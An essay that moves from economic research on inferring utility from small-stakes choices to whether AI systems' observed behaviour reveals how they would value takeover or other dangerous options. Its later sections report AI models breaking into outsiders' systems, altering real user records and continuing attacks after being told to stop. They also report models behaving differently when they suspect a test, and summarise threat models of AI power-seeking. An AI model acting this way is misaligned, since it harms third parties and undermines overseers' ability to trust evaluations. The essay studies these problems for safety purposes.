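Choices between gambles reveal more than how someone ranks outcomes. Suppose we set u(0) to 0 and u(100) to 100, and offer someone either $40 for certain or a gamble that pays $100 or nothing. If she is indifferent when the chance of winning is 60%, the gamble's expected utility is 60, so u(40) is also 60. By repeating this with other amounts, we can trace her utility curve from $0 to $100, with only its zero point and scale left arbitrary.

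These choices don't restrict the curve above $100. Suppose two travelers both have u(x) = x up to 100, so all their earlier choices were the same. The first traveler's utility keeps rising in the same way above $100. The second needs $100 for a ticket home and has no use for more, so her utility stays at 100. Each can now take either $90 for certain or a 1% chance of $10,000. The gamble's expected utility is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 for the first traveler, who takes it, but only 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the second, who takes the $90.

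If we assume less than a complete curve, we can still find a range for u(10,000). If more money is never worse, u(10,000) is at least 100. If each extra dollar is also worth no more than the one before, u(10,000) is at most 10,000. The gamble is then worth between 1 and 100, so we still can't predict the choice. But if the chance of winning were 0.5%, the gamble would be worth at most 50, and we could predict that both travelers would take the $90.

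### Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under a common assumption about utility, refusing small gambles can imply refusing much larger ones. He assumed that a person maximizes the expected utility of her total wealth, and that her utility curve is concave, so each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the last. If she always refuses an even chance to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich or poor she is, then she would also refuse an even chance to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, however large.

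We can prove this by dividing her wealth into blocks of $110.

1. If she refuses the gamble at wealth w, gaining $110 adds no more utility than losing $100 takes away: u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).
2. Because the curve is concave, the $100 just below w is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $110 just below w. Each block is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it.
3. Call the value of the first block she could gain 1. The next is worth at most 10/11, the one after that at most (10/11)², and so on. All the blocks she could ever gain are together worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11.
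4. Below her current wealth, each block is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it. Losing eight blocks, or $880, therefore costs her at least 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸ ≈ 12.6.

A loss of $880 thus outweighs any possible gain, and a loss of $1,000 is worse still.

Economists draw two lessons from the theorem. First, a strong assumption about the form of utility lets them predict large-stakes choices from small-stakes ones, since a person's refusals of a gamble over $210 determine how she would respond to an offer of a billion. Second, the assumption must be wrong if people refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth, because it predicts that they would also turn down the billion, and hardly anyone would. The small-stakes choices fit the assumption perfectly, so the error shows only in its prediction about large stakes.

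The premise that she would refuse the small gamble whatever her wealth goes beyond the data, because nobody has observed her choices at every level of wealth. But a narrower premise still leads to an extreme conclusion. Suppose she would refuse the small gamble only if she were between $1,000 poorer and $10,000 richer than she is now. The same reasoning implies that she would also refuse a gamble with even chances of losing $1,000 and gaining $900,000.

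### Replies to Rabin

As Schechter (2006) explains in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. On their view, people can evaluate gains and losses separately from what they already own. Suppose each dollar gained adds 1 to someone's utility and each dollar lost subtracts 1.2. She refuses to risk $100 for $110, because 110 is less than 120, but she would risk $1,000 for any gain above $1,200. Her refusals at different levels of wealth all concern the same two points on her utility curve, so they don't form a chain and the proof fails.

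Economists disagree about whether this still counts as expected utility theory. The example also describes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which Rabin considered the likely cause of small-stakes refusals. The reply avoids the absurd prediction by treating the refusals as evidence only of how she compares losing $100 with gaining $110. Predicting her response to larger gambles then requires a new assumption.

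Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility, so abandoning expected utility is not enough to avoid the problem.

### Lotteries for real money

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested how people's caution changes as payoffs grow. They recruited 212 people at three American universities, mostly students but also some business school faculty. Each person made ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one.

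Holt and Laury then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. They paid real money for some of these choices and described others as hypothetical.

| Payoffs multiplied by | Safe lottery | Risky lottery | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 or $1.60 | $3.85 or $0.10 | 5.2 | not tested |
| 20 | $40 or $32 | $77 or $2 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
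| 50 | $100 or $80 | $192.50 or $5 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 | $180 or $144 | $346.50 or $9 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

People became much more cautious when the larger payoffs were real. Of the 150 people who faced real payoffs at 20 times the original level, 84 made more safe choices than before and 20 made fewer. The results at the two largest scales are less certain because only 19 and 18 people faced them.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had suggested studying large stakes with hypothetical questions, assuming that people often know how they would behave. But the hypothetical answers here did not show the increase in caution. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* concludes more broadly that neither hypothetical choices nor low-payoff choices predict high-payoff choices well.

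Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that everyone had faced the small payoffs first, which might have affected the later choices. In a second article, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2005) therefore gave each person only one set of payoffs. With real money, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.7 at the original level to 6.7 at 20 times that level, with 48 people in each group. With hypothetical money, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7.

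### Three formulas for the same small choices

The lottery results also show that formulas with similar predictions for small stakes can give different predictions for large ones. One common formula, constant relative risk aversion, implies that choices stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. Another, constant absolute risk aversion, implies that choices stay the same when the same amount is added to every payoff. With suitable settings, both predict about five safe choices at the original payoffs. At 20 times those payoffs, participants made an average of 6.0 safe choices, while constant relative risk aversion still predicts about five and constant absolute risk aversion predicts nine.

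Holt and Laury combined the two formulas into

u(x) = (1 − exp(−a x^(1−r))) / a,

and estimated a = 0.029 and r = 0.269 from the real-money choices at all four scales. This curve fits most of the averages closely. But it would have been hard to find from the small payoffs alone. According to the estimates, relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, is about 0.30 at $2 and 1.2 at $180. If a were zero, it would be 0.27 at every amount, which is almost the same at $2.

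The combined formula also gives absurd results for payoffs larger than those used to estimate it. Its utility can never exceed 1/a, and $100 already provides 57% of that maximum. An even chance of winning a prize of any size or nothing provides at most 50%. Someone with this utility curve would therefore prefer $100 for certain to an even chance of winning a million dollars.

### Ultimatum games

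In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject small ones.

Suppose a player rejects $2 out of $10 but would accept $3. She may value refusing an unfair split at just under $3, whatever the total, or she may demand at least 30% of any total. Both explanations fit everything she does when the total is $10. If she were offered $20 out of $100, she would accept under the first explanation and reject under the second.

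To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers have run games in places where they could afford very large stakes relative to local wages. Slonim and Roth raised the stakes 25-fold in Slovakia and had people play ten rounds against different partners. The largest stakes came from an experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues with 458 people in eight Indian villages, which they reported in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). They encouraged the proposers to make low offers so that they could see how often people rejected them. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, give the results of both experiments:

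| Country | Total to divide, in hours of local wages | Share of offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2.5 | 17.1% |
| Slovakia | 12.5 | 12.1% |
| Slovakia | 62.5 | 8.8% |
| India | 1.6 | 46% |
| India | 16 | 36% |
| India | 160 | 20% |
| India | 1,600 | 0% |

The Indian figures come from one version of the experiment. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), an outline of the study, reports that players rejected one of 24 offers at the highest stakes, which were worth about a year's income. The results don't fit the explanation that people demand a fixed share of any total, but people may still care about fairness at these stakes, since rejecting a low offer could cost them months of wages.

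Raising the stakes had less consistent effects on proposers. In the Indian villages, they offered more money but a smaller share as the total grew. In Indonesia, their offers did not change significantly when the total rose from $2.50 to as much as $100. In France and Romania, their offers moved closer to an equal split when researchers multiplied the total by 50.

### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe*, tested whether people become less honest when they could gain more from dishonesty. Their assistants handed 17,303 "lost" wallets to employees at banks, hotels, post offices and other institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries. The assistants said they had found the wallets on the street, then left. The wallets were transparent and contained a key, a grocery list and business cards with an email address for the supposed owner. Some also contained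 the local equivalent of $13.45.

Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. Across the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, employees reported 46% of wallets with no money, 61% of those with $13.45 and 72% of those with $94.15.

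Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the increase, because security cameras and witnesses made little difference to it. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that keeping a wallet feels more like theft when it contains more money. Survey respondents said it would feel that way, though their answers about hypothetical wallets may not match what they would do with real ones. The study is also narrower than its title suggests. Scientific American points out that it can't show what passersby do with wallets they find on the street.

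### Predicting the direction of the change

Cohn and colleagues tested whether people could foresee the wallet study's results by asking 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict reporting rates in the United States.

| Money in the wallet | Average prediction, public | Average prediction, economists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 55% | 66% |

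Only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists correctly predicted that people would report a wallet more often when it held more money. Knowing how often people return an empty wallet would not have helped them predict this, since that rate is compatible with either an increase or a decrease.

Theorists did better with ultimatum games, but only in part. Karagözoğlu and Urhan list several who predicted that responders would reject fewer offers as rejection became more costly. They disagreed about how proposers would behave. Some expected more generous offers because proposers would have more to lose from a rejection, while others expected less generous ones because responders would accept less. Small-stakes behavior alone did not favor either prediction.

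Data from several stakes can reveal a trend. In India, the rejection rate fell by an average of about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in stakes between 1.6 and 160 hours of wages. Extending this trend to 1,600 hours gives a rejection rate of about 6%, reasonably close to the observed 0%. Results from the wallets with $13.45 would likewise have correctly predicted the direction of the change for those with $94.15.

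But a trend may not appear in the range a researcher studies. Early ultimatum experiments that compared totals of about $10 and $100 found little effect, and a 2003 survey concluded that any effect of stakes was surprisingly weak. A trend can also reverse. Reporting rates for wallets rose with the amount of money inside, up to $94.15, but if a wallet held $10,000, an employee's temptation to keep it might outweigh the discomfort of feeling like a thief. We can't tell from the experiment whether reporting rates would eventually fall, or at what amount.

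## What an AI system's observed choices show about options it has not had

Developers can watch an AI system make millions of choices without ever giving it the chance to take over a bank's funds or copy itself to computers that nobody supervises. They still want to know how it would rank those options. Here, a system's valuation means whatever ranking of options accounts for its choices, whether or not the system has feelings.

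### The argument in four steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives an AI system a genuine option of successful rogue behavior, such as sabotage or seizing power. Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs, but a test on a dangerous one would expose them to the very risk they want to measure. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". In the terms used for the train, the argument runs as follows:

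1. The system's record comes from menus without certain options, such as acquiring resources on a large scale.
2. Many valuations of those options fit the record equally well.
3. No assumption that researchers have tested selects one of these valuations.
4. The record therefore doesn't identify how the system values those options.

Suppose an AI system plans a town's bus timetables. It may spend up to $100 a day on computing, and it has always returned the money it didn't need. Nobody has offered it lasting control of the town's treasury.

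| What the system values | What it does with unspent money | What it would do if it could take the treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Good timetables, made with permission | Returns it | Decline |
| Good timetables, and resources once they are large enough to make it independent | Returns it | Accept |
| The council's approval | Returns it | Decline if the council could find out |
| Any money it can get | Keeps it | Accept |

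The record rules out the last row, unless the system returned the money only because it expected to lose more by keeping it. The first three rows fit the record equally well because they differ only over options the system has not had.

Several writers have argued that the harmful rows deserve attention. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that AI systems trained like today's could learn goals that extend beyond the situations they were trained in, and pursue them by seeking power. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra describes a hypothetical system that behaves safely in the laboratory and later tries to overthrow its makers. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people must succeed on the "first critical try". He claims that they lack the time and the repeated attempts that science usually needs, not that the problem is beyond human science.

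The first step also becomes harder to avoid as systems improve. Carlsmith points out that a system with strong enough hacking skills has dangerous options in almost every situation, so fewer safe tests remain. Other situations can't be tested no matter how much risk testers accept. For example, nobody can observe how a system behaves in a world where someone has already cured cancer.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Each main reply adds an assumption that would select one valuation or at least narrow the range.

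### An unidentified valuation may be harmless

The argument rules out none of the first three rows of the table. Concluding that the system would take the treasury requires another premise about which row is true. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) needed a separate argument with six premises to reach a conclusion about catastrophe. He also considers it an open question which training flaws lead to which kinds of dangerous behavior. A system that learned to cheat on its tasks might never try to seize power.

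The four steps apply to people too. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. That confidence is reasonable, and it draws on other people's records as well as Bob's. Many people have had the opportunity to kill a friend, almost none have done so, and Bob resembles them in most ways that matter. We have no comparable record of AI systems that could have taken a treasury.

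How much the gap matters depends on what is at stake. Suppose that giving the timetable system control of the treasury would save the town $10,000 if the system behaved well and cost $10 million if it didn't. The town gains on average only if the chance of bad behavior is below about 0.1%. The council can't learn whether the chance is that low by watching the system return computing money for more days, because all three remaining valuations predict that behavior equally well.

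### Asking about large options in words

Researchers can run a test on language models that was impossible with the taxi driver's routes, because they can describe an option and ask the model to rank it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of descriptions to 23 models and made each answer "A" or "B", then repeated the questions with the order reversed.

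They fitted a random utility model to the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 0.5 and x's average is higher by 1, the model should pick x 84% of the time. If it is higher by 2, the figure is 98%.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

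Mazeika and colleagues then scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. The models' utilities correlated moderately with non-coercive power, regardless of model size. Larger models tended to rank coercive power low, though some capable models were exceptions.

These results contradict the view that language models have no consistent ranking of large outcomes. But the menus were hypothetical, and the models did not receive the options they picked. Using the fitted utilities to predict choices among real options requires assuming that a model acts on the ranking it gives in words. The same assumption failed for people in Holt and Laury's lotteries, where large real payoffs made people more cautious and their hypothetical answers did not show most of that increase.

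A model's answers can conflict. GPT-4o's pairwise choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Anyone predicting the model's actions has to decide which kind of answer to rely on.

### Extending small choices to large ones

Another reply is that a large option shares its features with small ones. Taking the treasury would involve acting without permission and harming other people, as would keeping $50 of the computing budget. If the system puts a heavy weight on permission, and that weight is the same at every scale, its refusal to keep the $50 predicts that it would also refuse to take the treasury.

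This reply depends on the span condition, which requires that the new option differ from familiar ones only in ways that familiar ones differ from each other. A takeover seems to violate this condition, because the council can switch the system off or retrain it after a small theft but not after a large enough one. A system that returned the $50 because it expected correction has never faced a choice in which correction was impossible.

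The reply also needs the weights to hold at quantities nobody has tested. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different quantities of various goods and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

which often matched the answers closely. On this curve, going from 1,000 units to a million adds as much utility as going from 1 unit to 1,000. If the questions stopped at 1,000, a curve that was flat beyond that point would fit just as well and add nothing, like the utility of the traveler who needed only $100. In a separate experiment on patience, the models chose between $1,000 now and a later payment of up to $30,000. Those answers don't restrict the value of a billion dollars.

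Choices about small sums may also be a poor guide to choices about larger ones, because resources are useful mainly for what they lead to. Mazeika and colleagues built 20 short scenarios in which a starting state led to a good or bad ending with known probabilities. Larger models came closer to ranking the starting states as if they valued them for their likely endings. A system with this pattern could ignore $50 because it buys nothing the system ranks highly, yet value a larger sum that does.

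A system that follows rules raises a related problem. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that a system's motivations need to produce safe behavior only on the dangerous inputs it meets, which is a much weaker requirement than covering every possible option. But he admits that this doesn't answer the worry that a system with some long-term goal might pursue that goal through the "nearest unblocked strategy", a route that its rules don't forbid. The system's refusals of familiar routes would not show how it values the new one.

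### Options that models got by accident

In 2026 several AI systems had real options that their designers had not meant to give them. In September Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, Claude models broke into systems that belonged to outsiders.

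These runs record choices from a larger menu, and they rule out some valuations that earlier records allowed, such as one under which a model abandons its task for some other goal as soon as it reaches the open internet. Anthropic found that every model kept working on its assigned exercise, and found no evidence of further goals, concealment or coordination between models. One model, Claude Mythos 5, looked for money, but only to pay for something its plan required. This shows that it would seek a small amount of resources to finish a task, but not how it would treat a much larger amount or a chance it considered safer.

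The runs also rule out a valuation that always ranks leaving a real company alone above completing an exercise. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded and altered a real company's user records. When researchers paused copies of the run and questioned the model, it agreed 89% of the time that the company was real and said 75% of the time that it had authorization. The researchers then replayed part of the run with different information.

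| Information added | Replays in which the model acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

This model's choices therefore depended much more on whether it had permission than on whether the target was real. The result is good evidence for the reply about shared features, but it concerns only one model, and the stakes were far below those of a takeover.

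Two other cases suggest that Claude models would sometimes rather quit a task than do anything to complete it. An unreleased research model lost access to its target and went on to attack neighboring systems. When researchers replayed the run with a command for ending the exercise without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding that the target was gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit when its exercise became impossible, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times and also attacked an outsider's system. An observer who thought that quitting was available would have concluded that the model preferred attacking to stopping, but its attempts to quit suggest that it might have stopped if it could.

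### Separating what a model values from what it believes

The case of Claude Mythos 5 is harder to interpret because its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Suppose continuing the task is worth B to a model, harming a real outsider would cost it H, and it gives the outsider a probability p of being real. If it continues, we learn only that

pH ≤ B.

In one replay, the model put p at 5%. If so, H could be up to 20 times B, and the model might care a great deal about real harm. If p was really 90%, H was at most about 1.1 times B. The attack alone doesn't show whether the model cares little about harm or wrongly thinks harm is unlikely.

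Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that their targets were part of a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run, the copies classed 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. How it interpreted the evidence seems to have depended on what it was already doing.

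The researchers also tried to change p directly. At one point in the run, stronger evidence raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When a line of output stated outright that the target was a live system on the public internet, however, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. These results fit neither complete indifference to real harm nor a firm refusal to risk it.

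In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, observed the same model in an exercise where it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it attacked a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test.

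Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run for AISI with simulated responses. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every replay they observed, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

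If the model acts on the p implied by those answers, then p was high and H must be small. But Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may instead carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. In that case, no single pair of p and H would explain both its answers and its actions. The mismatch between answers and actions also weakens the case for predicting a model's actions from utilities fitted to its answers. Most of the other models they replayed showed the same mismatch.

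A further experiment by Anthropic casts doubt on whether Mythos 5's choices reflected a stable valuation. Researchers reminded the model which systems were in scope, then let it continue. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The options were the same in both cases, so the model was responding to something else.

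### Offering a simulated version

Developers could also build a convincing imitation of a dangerous option and see whether the system takes it. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith observes that people got the moon landing right the first time by practicing in similar settings with lower stakes. Testing with an imitation assumes that the system would treat the real option the same way, either because it can't tell them apart or because the difference doesn't matter to it.

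Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with an opportunity to attack someone outside the exercise. They also looked at the reasons the models gave for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted to deliver the attack | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
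| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom differ in the same way as the resident's zero bus trips and zero train trips. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly declined the attack. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it couldn't carry out the attack, so its zero is weak evidence about what it would do if it could. This reading relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their choices.

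Awareness of the test can bias the attack rates in either direction. A model that thinks its target is fake may attack more readily than it would attack a real one. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% may be too high. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models, which attacked much less, raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

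Anthropic had similar difficulties with its own simulated exercises. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every one of those runs, the model had expressed a correct belief that the situation was fake in some way. In other tests, UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by two Claude models, but could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognized the test.

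If a system can tell an imitation from the real thing, the two are different options. Its choices about imitations then put no limits on how much it values the real thing, however many imitations it declines. More realistic tests help, but developers also have to think of the right situations to test. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a test in which the exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

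### What training and simplicity add

Developers know much more about an AI system's origins than an economist knows about a shopper's. They choose its training data and reward some behaviors over others, which might make some valuations much more likely.

Training affects behavior in situations it didn't include. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could complete only by attacking an outside company. None of its eight standard models attacked the company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. More safety training also reduced biased reasoning in scenarios that the training had not used. Mazeika and colleagues found that retraining a model to match the views of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias in new scenarios.

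These results support a general link between training and later choices, but they don't show how much a system values an option that was missing from both the training and the tests. Training rewards what a system does, so two valuations that lead to the same behavior throughout training earn the same reward. Which one the system learns depends on the learning process, which researchers understand poorly. Anthropic examined its own training records but could not find a definite cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

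Simplicity might help us choose between valuations that fit the observed choices equally well. Valuing good timetables only until it is possible to seize the treasury involves a condition that simply valuing good timetables doesn't, so simplicity counts against it and other valuations with an arbitrary threshold. Simplicity helps much less in ruling out the third row of the timetable example, because "do whatever earns approval" is about as short as "do what the council permits", and the two differ only when the council can't find out.

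### Reading a model's valuation from inside

Researchers can examine the numbers a neural network computes while it processes a description of an outcome. These numbers are a different kind of data from choices, so the proof that observed choices fit many valuations doesn't apply to them. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear models, called probes, to predict an outcome's fitted utility from these numbers. For larger neural networks, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

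The probes, however, were trained on the same hypothetical answers. They show that a model's internal state contains information about those answers, but they don't independently measure how the model would act. To use a probe for an unavailable option, we have to assume that it measures the quantity that drives real choices and that this quantity works the same way for options the model has never had.

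Anthropic used other tools to look for beliefs that Mythos 5 hadn't written down, including one that translates the model's internal states into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, this tool's output gave some indication that the internet was real. The tool sometimes invents content, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak. But even a rough measure of p would help to separate p from H, which the model's actions could not do.

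### What each assumption would allow

Each assumption below would support a different conclusion about an option that a system has never had.

| Assumption | Conclusion it would license |
|---|---|
| None beyond the record | Any valuation of the option is possible |
| The option has no new features, and the weights on familiar ones don't change with scale | The system's small choices predict its large ones |
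| The system acts on the rankings it gives in words | Fitted utilities show how it ranks the option |
| The system treats a simulated option like a real one | Accepting or declining the simulation puts a limit on the real option's value |
| Training reliably produces the valuation that developers intended | The system would decline the option if they intended it to |
| A probe measures what drives choices, including choices about untried options | Researchers can estimate the option's value without offering it |
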